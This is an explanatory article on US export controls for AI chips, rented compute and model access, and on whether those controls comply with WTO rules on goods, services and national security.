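# Export controls on AI compute and the trade rules for digital goods

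## What is controlled, and which trade rules does it meet?

Export controls on AI compute are government rules that limit who may obtain the computing power used for artificial intelligence. They apply to advanced chips, computing time rented over a network and sometimes finished AI models. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

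BIS gave mainly military reasons for its first rule on AI chips, in October 2022. It feared that China would use advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, design weapons of mass destruction and monitor its citizens, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls*, a 2023 note in the American Journal of International Law. At the time, China made no chips of equal quality, and every high-end chip in the world had some connection to American technology, so Washington could hope to cut off China's entire supply, including chips from outside the United States.

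The United States and China both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members have made binding promises about how they treat each other's trade. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. The GATT has a general ban on most export restrictions but the GATS does not, so the ban can apply to a form of compute only if that compute counts as a good rather than a service.

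### From chip to model

An AI chip may cross several borders before anyone uses it, since one country may supply the design software, another the manufacturing machines and a third the factory. The finished chip is a physical product with a customs code, and the GATT applies to it. The same is true of servers, the computers in which manufacturers combine AI chips with memory and networking equipment.

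The servers in a data centre cross the border as goods, and a foreign company often brings in money to build and run the site. A cloud company that opens a data centre abroad supplies a service through what the GATS calls "commercial presence", so one data centre can involve both the GATT, which covers goods, and the GATS, which covers services.

A customer who rents compute sends data and instructions to a data centre in another country and gets the results back, while the chips stay where they are. In trade law, this remote access looks like a computer service. BIS advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred, as the law firm Mayer Brown recounts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Since November 2026 BIS has controlled rented compute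 through the chips, requiring a licence for them if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

Model weights are harder to classify under trade rules. They are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the file and knows how the model is built has the model. A drive that holds the file is a good, but if the developer sends the file over a network, it does not pass through customs, and WTO members have never agreed whether such a transmission is a good, a service or something else. Weights fit more easily under US export law, which covers "technology" as well as objects. BIS created a control-list entry for the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025, but never enforced it and removed it in November 2026.

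At the end of the chain is paid access to a model that remains on its developer's servers. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer. On its face this too is a service, yet on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe in *Sovereign by necessity?*

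The order also reached foreign nationals inside the United States. Under the US "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as exporting it to that person's home country. It is doubtful that a model's answer releases any technology, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* lays out the case against. The user never sees the weights, architecture or source code, and BIS has previously held that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

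Commerce could reply that a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. But the EAR do not treat handing over a finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can, with effort, work back from it to the source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS express power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power in June. The bill is weaker evidence than the text of the regulations, since legislators sometimes confirm powers an agency already has. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June.

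### How a US licence works

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS keeps a control list that places advanced AI chips under entry 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. BIS also sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way.

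Since November 2023 an exporter has also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in one of those places, wherever the buyer is located. The Singapore office of a Chinese firm therefore counts as Chinese for this purpose, as BIS restated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

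Some restrictions apply to named parties. Exporters need a licence to send specified items to companies and organisations on the Entity List, even if those items would not otherwise require one. BIS can also write privately to a single exporter to say that a particular transaction needs a licence, as in the June 2026 order to Anthropic.

The exporter then applies, and BIS reviews the application with other agencies. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to persuade officials not to refuse. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its facts. The policy can also affect whether companies apply at all. When BIS moved one class of chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply under the milder policy (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced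 Computing Commodities*, 2026). A count of refused licences would therefore understate how much trade a presumption of denial prevents.

US jurisdiction does not end at the American border. The EAR also cover "reexports", from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The foreign direct product rule goes further and covers goods that were never in the United States. As BIS defines it in *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item falls under the EAR in either of two cases:

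- The item is the direct product of specified US-controlled technology or software.
- A plant made the item, and that plant, or a major component of it, is itself the direct product of such technology or software.

Not every item subject to the EAR needs a licence, so the exporter has to check the item's classification, destination, recipient and use.

A factory in Taiwan that uses machines built with American technology to make an AI chip to a Chinese company's design may need a US licence to deliver the chip, even if it has never been in the United States. BIS has used this power together with the Entity List. When it listed 13 entities, made up of two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, it told foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs) that they would need a licence to supply them, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported in *More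 Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In 2022 the United States made about 12 per cent of the world's semiconductors and none of the most advanced, so controlling only exports from the United States would have missed much of the supply.

### How BIS measures a chip

The main licence thresholds rest on a measure of speed called total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) give the formula in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*:

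TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × b

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply–accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula counts it twice. The letter b is the length of the numbers in bits. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by b stops a chip from scoring higher merely because its maker quotes the speed for shorter numbers. If a chip handles several lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

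Nvidia advertises its 2024 B200 processor at 20,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the nominal speed. TPP excludes the shortcut, which leaves 10,000 trillion. Nvidia counts each multiplication and each addition as a separate operation, so MacTOPS is half of 10,000, or 5,000. The TPP is then 2 × 5,000 × 4 = 40,000.

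A chip falls under the strictest part of entry 3A090 if its TPP is at least 4,800. The B200's TPP is more than eight times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualifies if its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could assemble a powerful cluster from many small chips, each below the main threshold. Exporters add up the TPP of every chip in a consignment, according to the text of the EAR on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces customs regulations.

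TPP measures only arithmetic performance, not how much memory a chip has or how fast data moves in and out of it, both of which matter a great deal for AI. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that combined a high TPP with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the resulting A800 and H800 in China. BIS has since dropped the connection test and placed separate controls on advanced memory. It has also limited both memory bandwidth and TPP for the chips it now reviews case by case.

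### US policy, 2022 to 2026

- October 2022: BIS imposed licence requirements on advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment for China.
- October 2023: BIS rewrote the chip entry in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which stopped sales of the A800 and H800 to China.
- December 2024: BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and new foreign direct product rules.
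- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and for the weights of some closed models.
- May 2025: The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- September 2025: BIS extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended the extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, as a notice in the Federal Register (2025) records.
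- December 2025: The administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved foreign customers in return for 25 per cent of the sales.
- January 2026: BIS began case-by-case review of applications to export the H200 and comparable chips to China.
- June 2026: Commerce imposed, and within three weeks withdrew, a licence requirement on foreign access to two Anthropic models.
- November 2026: In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS restricted chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies, required licences for five more countries (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

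The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sees a clear long-run expansion of controls behind the reversals. That is true of the range of activities controlled, but not of chip speed, since the fastest chip a Chinese buyer may hope to receive got faster in January 2026. BIS can also change course quickly, because Congress has exempted these rules from the usual duty to publish a draft for comment first. The January and November 2026 rules both took effect on the day of publication.

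### What WTO members have promised

Much of the GATT concerns duties on imports. Each WTO member keeps a schedule of the highest duty it may charge on each listed product, called a tariff binding. Charging more breaches Article II of the GATT. Many members have also joined the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, which commits them to bind duties at zero on a list of products that includes computers and many semiconductors. A group of participants lengthened the list in 2015. The zero rate applies to imports from every WTO member, including those that never signed the agreement.

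The most-favoured-nation rule in Article I of the GATT requires each WTO member to give every other member the best treatment it gives to any country. The rule covers formalities for exports as well as imports. If a licensing system sorts destinations into groups, any member in a less favoured group could therefore bring a complaint.

Article XI of the GATT forbids quantitative restrictions (bans, quotas and restrictive licences) on both exports and imports, subject to exceptions. Other rules cover duties, taxes and other charges. The GATT's drafters preferred duties because a trader can see, calculate and pay them, whereas a ban or a discretionary licence can stop trade however much the trader is willing to pay. The agreement also has a security exception, which lets a government depart from its commitments in order to protect its essential security interests.

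The GATS is looser. Its most-favoured-nation rule applies across services, though members could list exemptions. Members must open their markets and treat foreign suppliers like domestic ones only in the sectors they have chosen to list, and on the terms they have written there. The United States could therefore face much weaker rules when it stops a foreign customer from renting a chip by the hour than when it blocks the export of that chip to the same customer.

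An export control lets the seller's government decide whether a product may leave the country, and a refusal brings in no revenue. A tariff is a duty that the buyer's government collects from the importer when the product enters. News reports often group the two as "chip restrictions", but the main GATT rule for export controls is Article XI, while the main one for tariffs is the tariff binding in Article II. Both measures can apply to the same chip. For example, a processor made in Taiwan and shipped through the United States to China faces any American import duty on arrival and needs an American export licence to leave.

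Governments also use import restrictions to back up export controls. In its November 2026 rule, BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion of its chip controls could face import restrictions and new export licence requirements.

The difference limits how much the usual trade policy remedies can improve access to compute. eTrade for all, in its summary of the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025), describes wider membership of the Information Technology Agreement and new GATS commitments as ways to make AI cheaper and more inclusive. A country that abolishes its duty on servers pays less for them, but it gains nothing if the exporting government refuses the licence.

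### Disputes without a court of appeal

A WTO member that believes another has broken the rules must first ask for consultations. If these fail, it can request a panel, usually of three experts, to hear the case. The accused member can block the first request, but only a consensus of all members, including the complainant, can block the second. The panel's report becomes binding when the members adopt it, which they do unless all of them object or one of the parties appeals. A member that loses and does not comply may face WTO-authorised trade retaliation.

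Brazil was part-way through this process in late 2026. It held consultations with the United States on 25 September over additional American import duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent, and requested a panel on 24 November. The United States used its one permitted objection, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

Appeals used to go to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven that needed three members to hear a case. Successive US administrations blocked new appointments as members' terms ran out, and in December 2019 the tribunal was left with fewer than three. It has heard no new appeals since. The United States says the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that WTO members had never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members,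 proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused again.

Panels still issue reports, but a losing government can appeal to the WTO's appeals tribunal, which has no members. Members of the WTO cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, so the complainant never obtains a binding ruling or the right to retaliate. Some governments, including China's, have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which binds only those that join. The United States has not joined, so it can still halt any case it loses over chip controls. WTO members held a session on making panel reports final on 27 October 2026, but that change would need American consent.

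## Do chip export licences breach the WTO's rules on goods?

China has brought a WTO case against the American chip controls, but it has not moved past consultations, the first stage. China filed the case (DS615) on 12 December 2022, two months after the first US rule on AI chips, and enlarged it in February 2023, September 2023 and January 2025. China mainly claims that the controls break the ban on export restrictions in Article XI of the GATT and the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I. Jaffe (2026) concludes in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* that whether such controls breach the GATT is "a surprisingly close call".

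### China's complaint and the American reply

China argues that the United States controls civilian goods to hold back Chinese technology and protect its own lead. As evidence of overreach, it cites the US control list, which has about 2,800 items compared with some 1,800 under international agreements, and the 29 steps a trader may have to take to comply with the EAR. It also objects that the foreign direct product rule forces other countries to follow American policy.

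The comparison with international lists weakens China's case because it implies that some export licensing is legitimate. China's broadest legal argument would apply to every export licence that officials are free to refuse, including those that China itself requires for rare earths.

The complaint contains seven claims under four WTO agreements, which Jaffe sets out in full:

| Provision | What it requires | What China alleges |
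|---|---|---|
| GATT Article I:1 | Equal treatment of all members in export rules and formalities | Products bound for China get worse treatment than like products bound elsewhere |
| GATT Article XI:1 | No export bans or restrictions other than duties, taxes and charges | The controls restrict exports to China |
| GATT Article X:1 | Prompt publication of trade rules | Washington told some chip companies to apply for licences before it published the October 2022 rule |
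| GATT Article X:3 | Uniform, impartial and reasonable administration of those rules | Washington does not administer the controls in this way |
| Article 2 of the agreement on investment measures (TRIMS) | No trade-related investment measure that breaches GATT Article XI | The controls are such measures |
| Article 28 of the agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) | Freedom for patent owners to transfer and license their patents | The controls prevent owners from doing so |
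| GATS Article VI | Fair administration of rules that affect services, with prompt review of decisions | The limits on what Americans may do for Chinese chipmakers fail on both counts |

The investment claim adds little because it depends on a breach of Article XI. The claims under Article X depend on how the United States published and administered the controls. In August 2022, weeks before the October rule appeared, Nvidia disclosed that it had received a private letter requiring licences for two of its AI chips. But the duty to publish covers only measures "of general application", and the United States could argue that a letter to one company is not such a measure. Article X:3 concerns how officials administer a rule, so China would need evidence about how BIS handles applications, and showing that the rule itself is harsh on China would not be enough.

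The United States agreed to consultations but did not defend the controls under any of these provisions. In its January 2023 reply, it called national security issues "political matters not susceptible to review" in WTO dispute settlement and claimed the authority to judge for itself what its essential security requires. A spokesperson for the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) had already said that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum", as TechNode (2022) reported. Jaffe has therefore constructed most of the American arguments on Articles I and XI on Washington's behalf, and US delegates made the few others in 1949.

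Russia and Taiwan asked to join the consultations, which a third party may do only if the accused member accepts that it has a substantial trade interest. On 9 February 2023 the United States accepted Taiwan and refused Russia, citing the invasion of Ukraine and doubting Russia's trade interest. Taiwan's request had cited its chip industry's 26 per cent share of world semiconductor revenue in 2021, according to the letter of acceptance from the US ambassador to the WTO, Pagán (2023). Taiwan said it did not intend to support China's complaint and was not expressing dissatisfaction with the American measures, the Taipei Times (2023) reported.

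China could have asked for a panel once 60 days had passed since it filed, but no request was publicly known by early December 2026. The US government's page on the case, USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists it as pending and shows nothing after the letters to Russia and Taiwan.

China has sought panels in other trade disputes. It asked for one against Türkiye over electric vehicles on 17 January 2025, a week after its last addition to the chip complaint, as a list of WTO documents kept by Taiwan's WTO Center shows. It has also taken the United States to a panel over the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law with large subsidies for clean energy, according to USTR's *2026 Trade Policy Agenda and 2025 Annual Report* (2026). So its restraint over chips is probably deliberate. The United States could block a Chinese victory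 by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members, and a Chinese defeat would give the controls legal approval that they now lack.

### Is a discretionary licence a restriction?

Article XI:1 of the GATT forbids export restrictions, "whether made effective through quotas, import or export licences or other measures". China's case is that a chip is a product bound for another member's territory, and that BIS restricts its export by requiring a licence. On this argument, none of the exceptions inside Article XI applies, since they cover matters such as food shortages and quality standards for commodities, and security has its own exception elsewhere in the GATT.

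If the argument that export licences breach WTO rules has a weak point, it is the claim that a licence requirement restricts exports. The requirement would be a formality if every applicant received a licence at once, so panels have asked whether officials can delay or refuse licences.

In *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), the European Economic Community challenged Japan's monitoring of chip export prices, which was meant to stop Japanese companies from selling below cost and followed American complaints about cheap Japanese chips. Japanese officials took up to three months to issue licences for chips bound for countries other than the United States, and the panel held that these delays were themselves a restriction under Article XI:1. It also held that export restraints a government calls voluntary can count as "other measures" under that article.

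A panel went further in *India – Quantitative Restrictions* (1999), which the United States brought and won. It held that any discretionary or non-automatic import licence is a restriction, because officials may refuse some of the trade. The Indian licences were for imports, but Article XI:1 treats import and export licences alike. The panel also drew on the earlier ruling on Japan's exports.

The closest case on exports is *China – Raw Materials* (2011), where the United States was again among the complainants. Chinese officials could ask exporters for an unspecified number of "other" documents before granting a licence. The panel found that because this discretion had no defined limits, the licensing system was a restriction. The Appellate Body later voided the licensing findings because the complainants had not set out that part of their case clearly enough. A future panel could still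 adopt the reasoning, but it would not be following a ruling in force.

Under the test from the Indian case, BIS licences are clearly restrictions because officials may refuse them. The milder review policy of January 2026 does not change this, since BIS can still refuse a licence.

Jaffe finds a possible defence for the United States in the *Raw Materials* report. The panel accepted that a licence can comply with Article XI if it only carries out a measure justified by another WTO provision, including the security exception, and adds no limits of its own. The licences would therefore be lawful under Article XI itself if BIS applies well-defined criteria and the exception covers the controls. But whether the exception covers the controls is the point in dispute, so the United States would still have to justify the underlying restriction before it could use the panel's reasoning to defend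 the licences.

### Does the ban cover only quota licences?

Article XI can be read more narrowly, so that "export licences" means only licences that share out a quota. For example, a government might allow 10,000 tonnes of a metal to be exported each year and give each exporter a licence for part of it. The drafters wanted to replace such schemes with tariffs. For a security licence, officials instead ask who will use the chip and for what, and there may be no cap on total exports. The United States could argue that the drafters never had this kind of licence in mind.

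Jaffe cites two precedents in support. The first is the Japanese chip case, which Jaffe takes to have concerned licences that worked like a quota. The second is the rare earths case that the United States, the European Union and Japan won against China in 2014. They used Article XI to challenge China's export quotas. To challenge its rules on which companies could export, such as requirements for minimum capital and a record of past exports, they relied instead on promises China had made when it joined the WTO.

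Neither precedent gives the narrow reading much support. The passage that the Indian panel quoted from the Japanese case is about delay, and Japan was policing prices, not dividing up a fixed quantity. In the rare earths case, the complainants could rely on a specific Chinese promise, and choosing that easier claim did not mean conceding the harder one. USTR has since listed "export licensing requirements" among the Chinese measures it is watching because they might restrict rare earth exports.

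The wording of Article XI also counts against limiting it to quota licences. It lists quotas and licences separately, and "licences" would add little if it meant only quota licences. South Korea read the word more widely in 2019, when it invoked Article XI against Japanese security licences that involved no quota. Even if the narrow reading were right, the newest American rules might still be covered, because they include a limit that looks much like a quota. Under the January 2026 policy, the computing power that a company ships to China in an eligible chip may not exceed half of what it ships to American customers in the same product.

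The United States has a better argument about chips made abroad, which it controls through the foreign direct product rule. Article XI:1 covers restrictions on "exportation" without specifying from whose territory. China could argue that this includes any restriction the United States imposes, wherever the chip is shipped from, while the United States could argue that each member's obligation covers only trade across its own borders. No panel has had to decide between these readings, and the decision would affect a large share of the chip trade.

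Several scholars treat the breach as easy to establish, usually giving it only a few lines. Jaffe cites Tao Du and Ziwen Ye, and separately Iryna Bogdanova, as suggesting that export controls may violate the GATT's main obligations, and complains that they hardly argue the point. Others go straight to the security exception. In a leading casebook, John Jackson, William Davey and Alan Sykes pass over Article XI on the ground that Article XXI allows security controls. *Not Trading With the Enemy*, a Journal of World Trade article on computer chips, also looks to the exceptions to decide whether such controls are lawful.

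Panels have been fairly consistent under Article XI about licences that officials may refuse, so Jaffe's description of the few existing rulings as "dizzyingly contradictory" seems too strong there. The doubt comes more from the lack of a ruling on a licence that a government defends on security grounds than from the text.

### Why a rule that names China looks discriminatory

Article I:1 requires that any advantage a member gives to a product bound for one country go "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product bound for every other member. (Jaffe's article describes Article I as outlawing most-favoured-nation treatment. It requires that treatment, and the rest of Jaffe's analysis takes it that way.)

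Two identical processors, one bound for Germany and the other for China, would ordinarily count as like products, but BIS applies stricter licence rules to the one bound for China. In its January 2025 addition to the complaint, China noted that American rules provide for a presumption of approval for some other destinations. An exporter who can expect approval for a sale to one of those destinations has an advantage that is missing when the buyer is in China and refusal is expected. China would not have to show that an application had been refused, because WTO law allows a member to challenge a rule "as such", on the ground that the rule itself requires officials to break the agreement. China could argue that a standing policy of denial is such a rule.

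The controls on Chinese-owned companies abroad are harder to bring under Article I, which compares the destinations of goods, not the nationality of buyers. A chip sent to a Chinese firm's office in Singapore is bound for Singapore, so Singapore might have a better claim than China. It could also complain on its own account, as could the other four countries that BIS brought under new licence requirements in November 2026.

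No panel has applied Article I to security export controls, and the WTO's index of its case law has no note on the subject. Jaffe infers that governments may expect such a claim to fail, and points out that the complainants in the rare earths case left Article I out. But China's rare earth quotas applied to exports to every country, so there was no favoured country to compare with.

A more ordinary explanation for the silence is historical. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through COCOM, and by common understanding they kept its business out of the GATT. The main targets could not have complained there anyway, because the Soviet Union never joined the GATT and China did not become a WTO member until 2001. Governments have also been wary of asking the WTO to rule on national security, because either outcome would damage the organisation. A great power might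 withdraw if it lost, while a ruling in its favour might encourage other members to plead security too.

### The vote of 1949 and Korea's case against Japan

Czechoslovakia, one target of the early controls, was a GATT member. In 1949 it complained that the United States required licences for exports to some European countries, mainly in the east, but not to others. It argued that, under the plain words of Article I, a government that controls exports must apply the same formalities to every buyer country. The American delegate replied that Article I did not require uniform formalities for restrictions imposed for security reasons. Jaffe notes that it is unclear whether the delegate was interpreting Article I or in effect relying on the security exception.

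Most of the governments that spoke avoided the question. Pakistan's delegate thought that the United States, as a pioneer of the agreement, would not have violated so fundamental an article, but said the case should be decided on the security exception alone. Cuba's delegate held that the exception overrode Article I, so there was no need to decide whether the United States had breached that article. Czechoslovakia asked for a working party to investigate but did not get one. The Canadian chairman declined to ask whether the licences conformed to Article I, and instead asked whether the United States had justified its actions under the exceptions. The complaint failed by 17 votes to 1, with only Czechoslovakia in favour.

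The vote is good evidence that the GATT's founders did not expect it to stop security controls, but weak evidence about whether such controls comply with Articles I and XI. The voters were governments, many of them American allies at the start of the Cold War, and they gave no legal reasons. If anything, the decision's reliance on an exception suggests that the controls would otherwise have breached the rules.

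Czechoslovakia had also invoked Article XIII, but the delegates did not discuss it. Under that article, a member that restricts exports of a product to one country must restrict exports of the like product to all other countries in a similar way. A rule that limits chip exports to China but not to Germany closely matches what the article prohibits, yet China did not include Article XIII in DS615. The omission may not matter much, because a panel that found a breach of Article XI would have little need to decide whether the United States had also applied the restriction unevenly.

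The nearest modern parallel is DS590. In 2019 Japan stopped allowing bulk licences, which cover many shipments at once, for exports to South Korea of three materials used in making chips and displays. South Korea complained under Article I, because Japan still allowed bulk licences for other destinations, and under Article XI, because the new licensing system restricted exports. It withdrew the case in March 2023 without a ruling. Its Article I claim was narrower than China's, because it challenged how Japan ran its licensing and not the existence of security controls. Still, the case shows that at least one American ally was willing to argue that a security licence can breach both articles.

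### The duty to notify

WTO members have come closest to a common position in a 2012 administrative decision. The Council for Trade in Goods, the committee of all members that oversees the GATT, told them to notify every quantitative restriction in force, on exports as well as imports, and to name the WTO provision that justifies each one. This includes non-automatic licences. The WTO's guide to these notifications lists Article XXI among the possible justifications, and gives restrictions on weapons and nuclear material as examples that nearly all members maintain. Even a government that restricts trade to comply with another treaty, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, has to cite a WTO provision.

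This is stronger support for China than anything in the 1949 record. Members would have no reason to ask for a justification of security controls if Article XI did not cover them. But the decision is about transparency, and a panel would not have to treat it as an interpretation of the treaty. On Jaffe's reading, the decision would also put almost every country with export controls technically in breach until that country justified them, which may be one reason governments have not pursued the argument.

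Jaffe knows of no American notification of the chip controls. China has not raised this in DS615, and its 2024 report on American compliance with WTO rules did not mention it either. It did raise a related matter at a WTO meeting on 4 April 2023, when it asked the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to explain their understanding on chip controls and notify it to the other members, Agence Europe (2023) reported.

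China's more recent protests have covered more measures and relied less on legal arguments. In its October 2025 report on American compliance, China objected to "unsubstantiated export control entity lists" alongside tariffs, subsidies and investment reviews, according to Kanth (2025), in *Trade*. In June 2026, after the US Commerce Department moved to close what it called loopholes in the chip rules, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson urged Washington to end its discriminatory measures. Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026), which reports those remarks, mentions no new step at the WTO.

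A member can also raise a "trade concern" in the Goods Council, which members discuss but the Council does not rule on. Members considered 38 of these in November 2026, five of them new, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). Of the 241 concerns raised between 1995 and May 2026, the complaining members had reported 85 as fully or partly resolved. These figures cover all types of trade measures and do not count export controls separately. At the same meeting, the Council asked the WTO Secretariat for a yearly analysis of how many notifications members submit and how promptly, which may draw more attention to missing notifications.

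If the United States notified its chip licences, it would have to name the provision that excuses them. It has already told China that it would choose Article XXI.

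## Does the national security exception cover AI chips?

Paragraph (b) of Article XXI, the GATT's security exception, overrides every other duty in the agreement. It allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect "its essential security interests", so long as the action comes under one of three headings:

- (i) It relates to nuclear material or the ores and other materials from which such material comes.
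- (ii) It relates to "the traffic in arms, ammunition and implements of war", or to trade in other goods carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".
- (iii) The member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold information if it believes disclosure would harm its security, and paragraph (c) covers action under the United Nations Charter. The WTO's agreements on services and intellectual property contain nearly identical exceptions.

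Only headings (ii) and (iii) are relevant to AI chips. The United States has not said which one it relies on. In earlier cases, it refused to choose and conceded only that the public evidence fitted heading (iii) best.

### Who decides whether the exception applies?

The United States reads the words "which it considers" as governing all of paragraph (b), including its subparagraphs. On this reading, a WTO panel could only record that a member had invoked the exception, so the exception would cover AI chips whenever the United States invoked it for them.

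Every panel to face this argument has rejected it. Panels let a member decide what is necessary and, within limits, what its essential interests are, but they check for themselves whether the action falls under one of the exception's headings. The first of these panels held that the exception is not "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny" (quoted in Kim, *Chip Security*).

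Grammar does not settle how to read the exception. American lawyers argue that everything after "action" is a single relative clause, so "which it considers" applies to all of it. One panel rejected this reading on grammatical grounds, while another thought grammar alone could not decide the question. Maruyama and Wolff (2023), both former general counsels of the Office of the US Trade Representative, call the first panel's analysis "largely incomprehensible" in *Saving the WTO from the national security exception*. They find the records of the 1947 negotiations more helpful.

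In those talks, the Dutch delegate warned that the exception might be "a very big loophole". John Leddy, for the United States, replied that the drafters had tried to allow for real security needs without letting in measures "which really have a commercial purpose". That would be hard if nobody could check a government's claim of a security need. But Leddy also said that nobody could accuse a member of breaking the rules by using the exception, although a country harmed as a result could seek "redress of some kind".

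Later practice favours the US position. When Britain banned Argentine goods during the Falklands War of 1982, the European Economic Community told GATT members that the exception required "neither notification, justification nor approval", and Canada and the United States supported that view. Nicaragua got a panel in 1985 to hear its complaint about an American trade embargo, but the panel's terms of reference barred it from judging whether the exception applied.

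On balance, the drafting record supports limited review more than no review. The practice shows that governments were reluctant to litigate about security, but it doesn't show that they agreed on what the text means. They have also moved away from the view that they don't need to notify anyone. By 2023, they had cited Article XXI for 108 of the trade restrictions they had notified to the WTO, about 15 per cent.

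### The rulings, 2019 to 2022

Ukraine brought the first case, *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. After seizing Crimea in 2014, Russia restricted road and rail traffic crossing its territory from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia offered no defence under the GATT's ordinary rules and argued that the panel had no jurisdiction. The panel took the case anyway and, in its 2019 report, applied a two-stage test.

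The panel first asked whether an emergency existed, which it treated as a question of fact. An emergency could be an armed conflict, a latent one, a heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic disputes would count only if they gave rise to military interests or a need to keep public order. In one paragraph, the panel found that an emergency existed between Russia and Ukraine, relying on two UN General Assembly resolutions and other countries' sanctions against Russia.

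The second stage was more lenient. Russia had to state its security interests in good faith, and its measures had to have a plausible link to them. A measure would fail only if it was "so remote from, or unrelated to" the emergency that it could not plausibly have served security. The panel added that the further a situation is from armed conflict, the more fully a government has to explain its interests. Russia won because, with a war on its border, the little it had explained was enough.

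*Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property* (2020) is the only case in which a measure has failed the second stage. Saudi Arabia had cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, and a pirate broadcaster called beoutQ was copying a Qatari network's channels. The Saudi authorities made it hard for Qataris to hire Saudi lawyers and refused to prosecute the pirates. The panel accepted that the break in relations was an emergency. It excused the obstacles to hiring lawyers as a plausible part of ending contact with Qataris, but not the refusal to prosecute, which had no link to that policy and also harmed rights holders from other countries.

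The United States lost the next two sets of cases at the first stage. In 2018 it had imposed duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, arguing that a worldwide glut was damaging industries it needed for defence. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye complained. In December 2022 the panels held that an emergency must be comparable to war in its effect on international relations, and that excess steel capacity was not. The US Commerce Department had found a threat to national security, but it had applied an American statute with a different test.

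*US – Origin Marking* followed the same month. The United States had required goods made in Hong Kong to be labeled "China", in response to Beijing's crackdown there. The panel defined an emergency as "a state of affairs, of the utmost gravity", in effect a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations. It noted that the United States and Hong Kong still traded and kept up official contacts, and found no emergency.

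No panel in the American cases reached the second stage. Jaffe lists the Hong Kong label among the measures that have passed the plausible-link test, but the panel never applied that test. The Russian and Saudi cases are therefore the only precedents on it.

Kim rightly complains that each panel defined an emergency differently. "Heightened tension or crisis" is a much easier standard to meet than a near-breakdown in relations. Kim also sees a contradiction between the steel reports and a 2023 report on China's retaliatory duties, in which the panel accepted that the United States had acted for security reasons. But that panel was deciding the narrower question of which WTO rules governed the steel duties, not whether the exception excused them. The steel panels had agreed with it on the narrower question.

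### Do civilian chips supply a military establishment?

No panel has ruled on heading (ii). It suits export controls better than heading (iii), which covers emergencies, because it applies in peacetime and requires no crisis. The panel in the Hong Kong case observed that heading (ii), unlike heading (iii), does not depend on how serious a situation is. Jaffe advises the United States to rely on heading (ii).

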